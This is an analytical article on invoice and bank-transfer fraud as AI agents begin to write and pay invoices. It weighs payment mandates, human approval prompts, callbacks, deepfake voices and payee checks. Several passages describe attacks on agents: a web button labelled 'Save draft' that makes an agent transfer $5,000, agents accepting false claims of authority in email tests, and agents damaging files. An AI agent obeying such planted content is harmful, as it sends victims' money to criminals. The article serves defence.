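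For bank transfers, there is more fraud among payments with strong authentication than among those without it, which the EBA and ECB attribute to selection. Banks tend to require strong authentication when a payment is large or risky. If a bank skips it for the monthly rent and requires it for a first payment to a stranger, most fraud will be among the authenticated payments even if authentication prevents a lot of it. These averages therefore can't show how much fraud authentication prevents. Comparing fraud before and after the requirement can't show this either, because complete figures for all the countries begin only in 2022.

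In 2024, criminals manipulated the payer in more than half of fraudulent bank transfers by value, or at least €1.25 billion. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that this share rose sharply from 2023. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that such manipulation was the main type of bank-transfer fraud in nearly every reporting country. The EBA (2025) said when announcing the figures that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers needs new measures.

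The $48,000 invoice would belong in this category. The customer's banking app would show her the amount and the criminal's account, she would confirm both, and the code would match. The European figures combine consumers with businesses and don't separate out invoice fraud, so the share for companies could be different. It may well be higher, because a false invoice works by getting the payer to approve it.

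The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that Irish losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025. The total doesn't distinguish payments made by deceived payers from those made with stolen cards.

Linking the code to the payment could have been the right decision even though a rising share of fraud involves deceiving the payer. If banks block most fraud that uses stolen passwords, criminals will probably trick the payer instead, and that share will rise even if total fraud falls. But total fraud has risen, so mandates for AI agents would at best deal with part of the problem.

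### Tests of agent payments

Experiments on payments by AI agents are at an early stage. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested software that looks for suspicious agent payments. Both work for Gordon AI, which supplied data from real agent payments, including 1,068 settlements. They used it to simulate honest traffic and 20 kinds of fraud, then set the software to send no more than about 10% of honest activity for review. It flagged 6.5% of honest sessions, which gives a baseline for the other results:

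| Simulated activity | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Claimed identity doesn't match the authenticated one | 100% |
| Reuse of a payment's identifying key | 96% |
| Swapped payee | 6% |
| Genuine seller charging 15–70% above its quoted price | 3% |
| Honest sessions | 6.5% |

The software detected eight of the 20 kinds of fraud, including a swapped payee, no better than chance. It scored perfectly on identity, but that test was easy because it only had to notice that two names differed. Each kind of fraud was tested in about 30 sessions, so individual results could be off by 19 percentage points.

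If the signature covered the payee, software could catch a swapped payee just as simply, by checking whether the account matched the signed one. It wouldn't need to judge whether a new account looked suspicious. Srivastava and Paul found a gap that signed mandates could plausibly fill, but they didn't test mandates. Their agents used x402, a protocol in which a service quotes a price and the agent pays before receiving anything.

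Overcharging is harder to prevent because the seller and its account are genuine. A mandate for an exact amount would block the extra charge, but one with a generous budget would allow it, which is another drawback of broad permissions.

The benchmark also includes accidental losses. In the simulated traffic, about 20% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries lead to a double payment, which is roughly nine double payments for every 100 payments attempted. A credential that works only once for each instruction would prevent them, so single use has some value even without an attacker.

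A criminal who reuses a valid authorisation is carrying out a replay attack. AP2's closed mandates include a nonce and name the party they are for, which makes them harder to present elsewhere. An open mandate is more exposed, because an agent could try to make several purchases under the same limits. AP2 forbids this but makes the shopping agent responsible for complying, even though the specification treats that agent as a potential attacker. The merchant and payment companies therefore need their own record of which permissions have been used.

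That record is hard to keep when requests arrive together, since two merchants can both find a mandate unused before either marks it as used. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2 for this reason. Neither AP2's specification nor Blackburn and colleagues' paper measures how much fraud its design prevents in real payments, so the European bank data is still the closest large-scale evidence.

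### Agents that delegate to other agents

The director's assistant might ask a bookkeeping agent to chase unpaid invoices, and the bookkeeping agent might ask an email agent to write to the customer. The customer needs to know whether the director's permission covers the email agent. South warns that these chains lack a clear way to narrow permissions as they pass from one agent to the next. AP2's current specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

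OAuth handles such chains awkwardly. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that each step would need another token nested inside the last, and that a token's contents can't change once a service has issued it. The paper proposes treating a delegation as a contract, with software checking its conditions each time the agent acts. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is on the company's network.

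The usual safety rule is that an agent can pass on its own permission or a narrower one, but never a wider one. Some systems enforce this with cryptography. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), notes that a language model may still choose the original permission. If the model wrongly includes bank details in the bookkeeping agent's permission, every later signature will preserve the mistake.

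### Withdrawing a permission, and keeping it private

The simplest way to limit an old permission is to make it expire quickly, as in AP2's one-hour example. An hour is long enough to buy trainers, but too short for settling an invoice due in 30 days. The supplier could set a later expiry on the mandate and let the customer check whether it has been withdrawn.

The customer should check the mandate when she pays as well as when she reads the email, because the approval may have become invalid in between. Zhou and Zhang describe how this can happen while a message waits in a queue, for instance because the recipient's contact details have changed. It can also happen after an email is sent, and the supplier can't reliably recall the message from the customer's inbox.

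Blackburn and colleagues would accept a recent saved answer for a small payment to a known payee but require a live check when the destination account has changed. The supplier must keep a server running for the live check, and an outage delays genuine payments, but these drawbacks seem reasonable for a change of bank details.

Mandates can also reveal too much. If the director's mandate showed that she could approve payments of up to $100,000 on her own, a criminal who saw it would know how much to ask for. AP2 uses selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal only the parts of a mandate that each company needs. The user's budget is in the Payment Mandate, so the shop doesn't have to learn it.

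A payment company that sees the hash of a basket could work out what is in it by hashing thousands of likely baskets and looking for a match. AP2 prevents this by requiring the merchant to use a type of signature that includes a random element, so two identical baskets produce different hashes.

Protecting privacy can make it harder to handle withdrawn permissions. With OpenID Connect, a central provider helps to verify tokens and can see who is dealing with whom. South and colleagues describe an alternative in which the user holds her own signed credentials and can show them without involving the provider each time, but they say it still needs work to match OpenID Connect's handling of withdrawn permissions. A live check with the supplier's server also reduces privacy, because it records when each customer is about to pay.

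### How much of this reaches email

Ordinary email carries almost no evidence that a person authorised an instruction. When the director connects an agent to her mailbox through OAuth, the customer never sees the permission she gave. South writes that the current version of OAuth works well inside one organisation when the agent acts straight away, but may fall short across organisations or when the work happens later. Both conditions apply to an invoice emailed to another company and paid three weeks later. An agent that operates a web browser under the director's login doesn't use OAuth permissions at all.

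AP2's mandates pass between shopping agents, merchants and payment companies rather than between email inboxes. According to its documentation, AP2 starts with card payments, and bank transfers are planned for later, whereas BEC victims mostly pay by bank transfer.

Nothing technical stops a supplier from attaching a signed mandate to an email. The two companies would need a common format, a safe way to exchange keys and an agreement that the customer will ignore any change of bank details that arrives without a mandate. A supplier with 500 customers would need that agreement from each of them. Until a customer agrees, a criminal can leave out the mandate, just as he can leave out a message signature.

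The customer can restrict her own agent to paying accounts already on file, without waiting for the supplier to act. Someone still has to decide whether to add the new account. If that person looks only at the email, the payment will carry a genuine signature and the money will go to the criminal.

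## Does a person's approval of each message settle the matter?

Many email agents show the user a draft and wait for a click before sending it. Suppose the finance director's agent drafts the email announcing the wrong bank account, and someone clicks "Send" in her session. The click shows that whoever controlled the session, whether the director or a thief who had taken it over, accepted what the screen displayed. It doesn't show that this person read the draft, that the screen included everything important, or that the draft was true.

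The director's approval could still save the customer's $48,000, because she knows whether her company has changed banks. If she looks at the account number, she can stop the mistake in seconds. The value of her approval therefore depends on how often people in her position check such details before approving a message.

### How closely people look

Programmers have used approval prompts more than almost anyone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they consider a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

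Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a director protecting her company's income may well do better. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

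Some users stop reviewing what an agent does altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

People who do check can also miss mistakes without realising it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people an AI coding agent and six programming tasks each. In some tasks the code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. A director's sincere assurance that she checked a draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is right.

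Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The experiment closest to ordinary email is *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), in which 126 people answered emails on their phones from a briefing about what to say. When the AI wrote the whole reply, they sent 78% of its replies unedited. Most had first told the AI what they wanted, so an unedited reply wasn't necessarily careless. But across two versions of the software, the AI wrote 83 full replies without any input from the user. About half of those left out a key point from the briefing, compared with 13% of the replies people wrote by hand.

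Medical staff seem to do better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invention in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single invented item is too little evidence for a reliable detection rate.

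Low use of AI drafts doesn't necessarily mean that people review them carefully. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. But the system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so many of the unused drafts were probably unnecessary.

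Medical reviewers may catch more partly because they are responsible for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to over-rely on automated output varies with the task, the interface and their accountability. A finance director is accountable for her company's bank details, but she may not feel accountable when she reviews her fortieth draft of the afternoon.

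### What login prompts add

Companies have years of experience with another approval prompt, the phone notification that asks whether the user is trying to log in. A criminal with a stolen password can trigger these prompts repeatedly until the user approves one. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports from Microsoft's studies that about 1% of users, or about ten people at a company of 1,000, accept a simple approval request on the first try.

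Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA?* attributes 25% of the security incidents Talos handled in the first quarter of 2024 to users accepting fraudulent login prompts. This is a share of those incidents, not of all prompts. Login prompts still stop far more attacks than they let through. A Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimates that requiring a second proof of identity reduces the risk of a compromised account by 99.22%.

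A false login request was accepted by 1% of people, while 86% of Anthropic's testers accepted a dangerous command. The tasks differ in many ways, but I think timing is a large part of the reason for the gap.

A login prompt that arrives while someone is having lunch is suspicious in itself. But the dangerous command arrived among genuine requests from an agent the tester was already using. A false draft from the director's own agent would arrive in the same way.

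Unnecessary messages make the problem worse. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) found that over 90% of participants did not want a notification at every login. It advises against sending one that often because people who get harmless notifications learn to see all notifications as unimportant.

The time each prompt takes is a smaller problem. *DuoLungo* (2026) measured an average of 7.8 seconds for a login approval with Duo, a widely used system. At that speed, a director could approve 50 emails a day in under seven minutes, but she would have little time to read them.

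### Can training make people better at it?

Companies already try to keep staff alert by sending them fake phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Everyone received one fake email a month, drawn from a set of ten.

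Training reduced the share of people who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the end.

Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the small effect. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, so most employees saw none in a given month, and more than half of the visits to lessons ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful anyway. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

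The trial measured clicks on links, but a fraudulent request to change bank details may contain no link. Accounts staff who handle invoices every day might also judge them better than hospital staff judge a holiday notice. Still, the result is a poor basis for relying on trained staff to spot fraud, because a criminal can send many requests and needs only one person to accept one.

### Asking less often

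If people stop reading approval prompts because there are too many, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. An email agent could send routine messages on its own and ask for approval only when a message names a new payee, changes bank details or concerns a sum above a threshold. South recommends a version in which software allows low-risk actions and sends unusual ones to the user for approval through a separate channel.

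Some products already vary their oversight by risk. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent had three levels: confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, a mode that required the user to watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and refusal of the riskiest tasks. The same document warns of attacks meant to wear reviewers down. If every email about bank details triggers an approval request, a criminal could send the agent dozens of harmless emails before the fraudulent one.

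*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can have a worse outcome than one that sends five. This conclusion is based on modelling rather than observation of people.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. A second saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked out, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for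 spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: it asked every time | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| An AI model | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people more careful. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for fatigue to set in, and a director with 50 drafts a day could respond differently. The unrequested actions also looked helpful, and none was an attempt at fraud. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that people will study a prompt just because it is rare.

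The third group did worst because its members put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when asked. Their few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without needing anyone's attention. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other two is less reliable. For bank details, "never send these by email" may be a safer rule than "ask me first", provided the company has another way to announce a genuine change.

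### Showing what changed

An approval prompt can also mislead someone who reads it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with a button labelled "Save draft" that transfers $5,000 to a criminal. If the approval prompt takes its description from the button, the user approves the transfer believing that it saves a draft.

Their alternative reads the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit and displays them outside the web page, where the page can't alter them. "Deny" is the default choice. Just before submission, the software checks that nothing has changed since the user approved. Irshad and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated tasks with several AI models:

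| Approval screen | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Description from the web page | 72% | 77% |
| Actual recipient and amount | 0% | 78% |

A program stood in for the human reviewer and refused anything the new screen marked as high risk. The result of zero therefore shows that the screen exposed every attack in the test, but it doesn't show that a busy person would notice them. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a study with real users.

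The same approach is harder to apply to email. An email's recipient is in a separate field, but a new account number may be anywhere in the text or in an attached invoice. Software would have to find the number and compare it with the company's records. The director could then see a short prompt: "This email gives customers an account ending 4417. Your company's account ends 9032." She would have much less to read than a full draft, and the mistake would be easy to notice.

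The prompt could also make her check something before she approves. *Implementing Number Matching*, from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends that users type a number from the login screen into their phone instead of tapping "Approve". Someone who isn't logging in has no number to type. An email agent could ask the director to type the last four digits of the new account from the bank's own letter, which she couldn't do if her company had no such account.

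Requiring a fingerprint or hardware key would keep the agent from approving messages on its own but, like signatures, wouldn't make the person read them. None of the studies above tested either measure on emails written by an agent, so the case for using them on such emails rests on experience with logins and on reasoning about how the fraud works.

### Which messages approval suits

Approval works best when the person approving already knows the truth and the prompt shows her the relevant fact. The director knows her own bank details, the prices she has set and the promises she is making on the company's behalf. It is worth interrupting her to check these, because she can't take back an email once a customer has acted on it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, which would help her tell these emails from routine ones.

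Asking a person to approve every message about meeting times or delivery updates probably does more harm than good, because the person gets used to clicking "approve". The person could let the agent send these messages without asking and correct the occasional mistake afterwards.

Approval also leaves a record. If the system stores the exact text shown on the screen, the time and the device, the supplier can later establish whether the director had a chance to stop the message. That is more than it would know about an email the agent sent alone. But the record doesn't show how carefully she read. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a long history of approvals isn't evidence that she wants the agent to stop asking.

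The customer is in a harder position because, unlike the director, she doesn't know whether the supplier has changed banks, even if her agent shows her the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side. A colleague who gives a second approval after reading the same email won't know either, so the information has to come from another source.

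## How well does checking through a second channel work?

The customer can check whether her supplier has changed banks by asking someone who knows, through a channel the email's writer can't interfere with. The usual method is callback verification, which means contacting the supposed requester using contact details already on file. Most large companies say they do this. There are good reasons to expect it to work, but nobody appears to have measured how much fraud it prevents.

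### The call, step by step

JPMorgan Chase's *Defending against business email compromise*, a guide for the bank's business customers, describes the callback as "the only true way to protect against BEC". Combined with the advice in BOK Financial's *Human behavior as a layer of defense* (2026), its rules give roughly this procedure for the $48,000 invoice:

1. An accounts clerk at the customer receives the request and holds both the change of bank details and the payment.
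2. She looks up the supplier's phone number in her company's own directory, where a colleague recorded it before the email arrived. She ignores any number in the email or its attachments.
3. She places the call herself. If someone rings her to confirm the change, she hangs up and dials the number on file.
4. She asks for the person accountable for the change, here the finance director, and asks whether the supplier has changed banks and what the new account number is.
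5. She records the time, the number she dialled, the person she spoke to and the answer.
6. A second employee checks that record. Only then does the company update the bank details and release the payment.

The wording in step 4 matters because a busy director can say yes without checking if the clerk reads out the account number and asks whether it is right. If she has to read the number from her own bank's paperwork, she will notice when it differs from the one in the email.

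A properly made call can expose all four false versions of the request, including the one the director's own AI agent sent by mistake, because the clerk hears the answer from the director herself.

### When both channels lead to the criminal

Calling to confirm an emailed request helps only if whoever controls the email doesn't also control the phone. Suppose criminals send 100 false requests and can intercept the callback for five of them. Calling can expose up to 95 of the requests. But if the clerk dials the number printed in each email, the criminals answer all 100 calls. She is worse off than if she hadn't called, because she wrongly believes she has verified the requests.

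In the annual payments fraud survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate treasury staff, one company described receiving new bank details by email from someone posing as a client (AFP, 2026). Its accounts staff made the mistake of confirming the details by calling the number in the email. The company's system then failed to update the details, so the payment went to the right account by accident. The fraudster asked again, and the company sent a wire, which came back because the fraudulent account couldn't receive wires. The company spoke to the real client only after the wire came back.

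J.P. Morgan warns that a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's mailbox may know that the customer calls back to check changes, and may phone first to "confirm" the change.

The directory may contain the wrong number. A criminal can ask the customer to update the supplier's phone number, then send new bank details a few weeks later. Texas Bankers Association's *Call Your Customers Not the Fraudster* (2022) describes losses in which banks tried to verify a payment but contacted the fraudster instead. It advises calling the number the customer gave when opening the account. Some insurance policies require a bank to wait before relying on a recently changed number, according to Miller Nash's *Scam Likely*.

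A call to the correct number can still reach a criminal. He may persuade a phone company to move the director's number to his own SIM card, or get into the supplier's phone system and forward her calls. This takes more work than faking an email, so it is a greater concern for a payment of $5 million than for one of $48,000.

A call can also reach an honest employee who doesn't know the answer. In one of J.P. Morgan's scenarios, the customer phones the supplier's accounting department, which checks with its chief financial officer by email. A criminal who controls the officer's mailbox approves the change, so the answer the customer gets by phone still comes from email, the channel the call was meant to check.

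Staff often skip the callback. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) mentions several incidents in which staff bypassed it or confirmed by email instead, sometimes in the same thread as the request. In a survey for Yooz, which sells accounts payable software, 49% of 750 American finance staff said they had approved or almost approved an unusual payment without extra verification because it seemed to come from a trusted source (Lagonsin, *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams*, 2026). The share who approved one must be smaller, because the 49% includes people who stopped in time.

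Some frauds never reach the customer's staff. According to Hurley (2026), the insurer Coalition found that one in five of its funds-transfer frauds in 2025 came from false instructions sent directly to a bank, with an average loss of $218,000. In some cases the criminals could answer the bank's follow-up security questions, for example by giving a mother's maiden name. The customer's staff can't call back to check a request they never received, so protection in these cases depends on the bank's own checks.

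### What the evidence says about callbacks

AFP surveyed 465 finance professionals in January 2026, and 94% said their organisation verifies transfer requests by calling an authorised contact on a number from official records. This measure got the most "very effective" ratings (63%) of the eight measures against BEC in the survey. Another 31% called it effective and 6% somewhat effective. The bank Truist sponsored the survey, though AFP says it alone wrote the questionnaire and conclusions.

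These ratings are opinions, and a treasurer whose company has never lost money to BEC may credit the callbacks even if no capable criminal has targeted it. The 94% counts every organisation that has the procedure, including any whose staff skip it under pressure. Adoption may also partly reflect insurance requirements. Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (2026) notes that insurers often make cover conditional on specific checks before a transfer.

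Another vendor survey produced a less favourable figure. Trustmi, which sells fraud prevention software, polled 525 finance and security leaders at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Georgia CEO's *One-Third of Organizations Say Finance & Security Disconnect Contributed to Fraud* (2025) reports that 21.5% said staff had followed validation steps that turned out to be ineffective. The published summary doesn't describe those steps, which could include calling the number in the email or making a proper callback that a criminal intercepted.

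Insurers could supply better data, but At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) doesn't separate companies that make callbacks from those that don't. It reports that 82% of At-Bay's financial fraud claims in 2025 began with an email and that the average theft was $285,000. Claims rose fastest among companies with revenue of $25 million to $100 million. At-Bay says these companies tend to lack formal controls, including procedures for verifying changes to supplier details, but it publishes no comparison to test this explanation.

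No controlled study of callbacks appears to exist. An insurer could run one by offering a free callback service to a random half of the companies it covers and comparing the two groups' fraud losses over several years. The trial would need tens of thousands of companies because fraud claims are rare.

In some individual cases, independent checks have stopped fraud. One company in AFP's case reports received a call from someone posing as its bank, with the bank's real number on the display. Staff escalated the request, then contacted the bank separately and learned that the request was false. In AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* (2026), a Truist executive describes an employee who received an urgent payment request that appeared to come from the boss while the boss was sitting beside them.

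Another company in the case reports made three payments totalling $150,000 after what looked like a routine request from a trusted supplier, and recovered only $915. A call to the supplier's usual number would probably have prevented that loss. Such cases can't show how often callbacks fail, because a company whose callback reached a criminal may not know what went wrong.

### The fake meeting at Arup

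In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, the message said that the company needed to carry out a secret transaction.

The employee was suspicious at first, but he put his doubts aside after joining a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues (Fortune, 2024). Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation. According to Business Insider, police told the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK that the criminals had made the deepfakes from publicly available video and audio.

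Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts. The money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, and they had made no arrests when they described the case in early February, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The police didn't name the company, but Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, according to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. Arup said that the criminals had used fake voices and images but that none of its internal systems had been compromised.

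The fraud succeeded partly because of a weakness in procedure, although commentators usually focus on the quality of the deepfakes. The employee had doubts about a message and resolved them in a meeting run by the same criminals. If he had phoned the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory, he would very probably have reached the real one, however good the fake video was, but the demand for secrecy discouraged him from making that call.

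### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested how well listeners can tell a clone from the original. They recorded 220 American speakers and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two of that person's recordings. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The experimenters didn't tell them that some voices might be artificial.

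| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers, median listener |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11% |

If we treat these medians as rates, a listener is about nine times as likely to accept the right person as to accept a similar-sounding stranger, which is why recognising a voice used to be good evidence of who was speaking. But the listener is only 1.2 times as likely to accept the right person as to accept a clone of their voice, so recognising a voice is now very weak evidence.

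In a second experiment, 300 other people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These listeners knew to listen for fakes, but an accounts clerk taking a routine call would not.

A clerk on a business call could have an easier task than the listeners in these experiments, who didn't know the speakers, couldn't ask questions, and heard clips that lasted about five seconds on average. A clerk who has talked to the finance director for years might notice an odd phrase or a wrong answer. Listeners in the second experiment did somewhat better with longer clips.

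Later work gives little reason to expect people to improve. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (September 2025) found that listeners tended to label clones as human. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (March 2026), a short training session changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

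It is unclear how often criminals use clones against companies. In AFP's survey, 6% of respondents reported a confirmed deepfake incident, but 40% didn't know whether they had had one. Phone fraud without cloning is also growing. Leeann Nicolo, who runs incident response at Coalition, told Hurley that the biggest change her team had seen was criminals posing as banks and other third parties over the phone.

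A proper callback is still fairly safe from voice cloning because the clerk dials the number on file and doesn't need to judge the voice. A criminal with a perfect copy of the director's voice can ring the customer, but he can't answer the director's phone unless he has hijacked it.

### Code words, apps and hardware keys

Some companies add a secret to the call. In AFP's survey, 42% used passcodes that only the two parties to a wire transfer know and that don't appear in email. Respondents rated passcodes "very effective" less often than callbacks (52% versus 63%). Instead of giving a spoken answer, the director can confirm with an app on her phone that shows the requested change, or with a hardware key that she must plug in and touch.

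| Method | What a criminal needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken code word | The word | Staff may write it in an email or say it to an impostor |
| Confirmation in an app | The director's phone, or a way to enrol his own | She may approve without reading |
| Hardware key | The key itself, and usually its PIN | Both companies need a system that accepts it |

A code word is the cheapest check and would have helped at Arup, where the employee could have asked the supposed chief financial officer for it during the meeting. But a criminal who hears or sees the word once can reuse it, so the two sides should change it after each use. They also need to agree on it in person or by phone, because anyone who hijacks a mailbox, or any AI agent that can search it, could find the word in an old email.

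In-app confirmation can show the director the exact account number, which a code word doesn't verify. Its security depends on enrolment. If the app lets someone register a new phone by clicking a link in an email, whoever controls the mailbox can register their own.

A hardware key is the hardest of the three to steal remotely, because the secret never leaves the device and nobody can be talked into reading it out. It makes sense inside one company, such as when a chief financial officer approves a transfer her staff have prepared. It is awkward between companies, because a supplier would have to register its key with every customer. No published trial has tested any of the three against invoice fraud, so this comparison is based on how each one works.

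One former treasurer told AFP that his company began requiring new suppliers to confirm their bank details in a recorded video call after someone used a deepfake to request a wire transfer through Slack. The recording may help an investigation, but the call is a weak check on a new supplier's identity because the company has no earlier contact to compare with the face on the screen.

### When an AI agent is on the line

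There seem to be no published tests of callbacks in which an AI agent places or answers the call, so the conclusions below are inferences from how callbacks fail among people and how agents behaved with email.

Suppose the customer's clerk phones the finance director to ask about the new account, and her AI assistant answers. The assistant finds the document with the wrong account number in her mailbox and reads it out. This is J.P. Morgan's scenario, in which an accounting department checks with a hijacked mailbox, except that software replaces the employee. Although the clerk dialled the right number and the assistant answered honestly, the call added no information beyond what was in the email.

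The clerk should therefore ask whether she is talking to a person and, if not, insist on speaking to the director. An AI assistant could safely answer from a record that neither it nor the email system can change, such as a list of accounts that the supplier's bank maintains. Otherwise, it should pass the call on.

The customer's own agent has some advantages over a tired clerk in placing the call. It won't skip the call on a busy day if software makes the call a condition of payment, and it can store a full transcript. However, a person on the phone can make the same false claims of authority that many agents accepted in the email tests. I would let the agent dial and ask, but have ordinary software choose the number from the directory, compare the digits in the answer with those in the request, and block the payment if they differ.

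A third problem is that an agent may have access to both channels. A code sent by text message works as a second factor because someone who breaks into the mailbox usually doesn't have the phone. But an agent that reads both the director's email and her texts can collect the code, so anyone who misleads or takes over the agent gets access to both channels. When the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested were told that their owner's accounts had been stolen, they made a related error by messaging one of those accounts to check the claim.

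If both companies use agents, the customer's agent could call the supplier's, get a fluent confirmation based on the same wrong invoice, and log the callback as complete. Its record of the call would look better than most records people write. At least one step has to reach either a person who knows the supplier's bank details or a record that neither agent controls.

### The payee name check

A bank's payee name check is an automated second channel. It compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains the version that European banks must now offer. When a customer starts a transfer, her bank asks the recipient's bank about the account, and gets one of four answers:

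- match
- close match, in which case she sees the name on the account
- no match
- verification not possible

The payer sees whether the name matches the account before the money leaves, and can still choose to pay if it doesn't. For the $48,000 invoice, the customer would enter the supplier's name and the criminal's account number, and would probably see "no match". The result comes from the receiving bank, so the writer of the email can't alter it. An AI agent can't misread it either if payment software takes the result directly from the bank and blocks anything but a match.

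A matching account name doesn't show that the supplier asked for the change. A criminal could open an account in a company name very close to the supplier's, or claim in the email that payments now go to a "collection agent" and give the name that is really on the account.

The United Kingdom has the most informative before-and-after evidence. Its regulator ordered the six largest banking groups, which handled about 90% of the relevant transfers, to introduce the check in 2020. Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reviewed the first year:

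| Outcome | Change after the check began |
|---|---|
| Payments sent to the wrong account by accident | Fell as a share of all payments |
| Relevant scams, as the six groups reported them | Rose |
| Relevant scams sent to accounts at participating firms | Fell |
| Relevant scams sent to accounts at other firms | Rose |

The regulator concluded that the check had probably prevented an even larger rise in scams during the pandemic. The last two rows only partly support this, because scams at participating firms would have fallen just as much if every criminal had opened an account at a bank without the check. Victims overall would then have been no better off. Some fraud clearly did move to those banks, and the figures can't show how much disappeared.

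Criminals also found ways around the warning. Some told victims that a new "safe" account was too recent to produce a match. Others gave the real name of the person whose account they were using, so the check showed a match.

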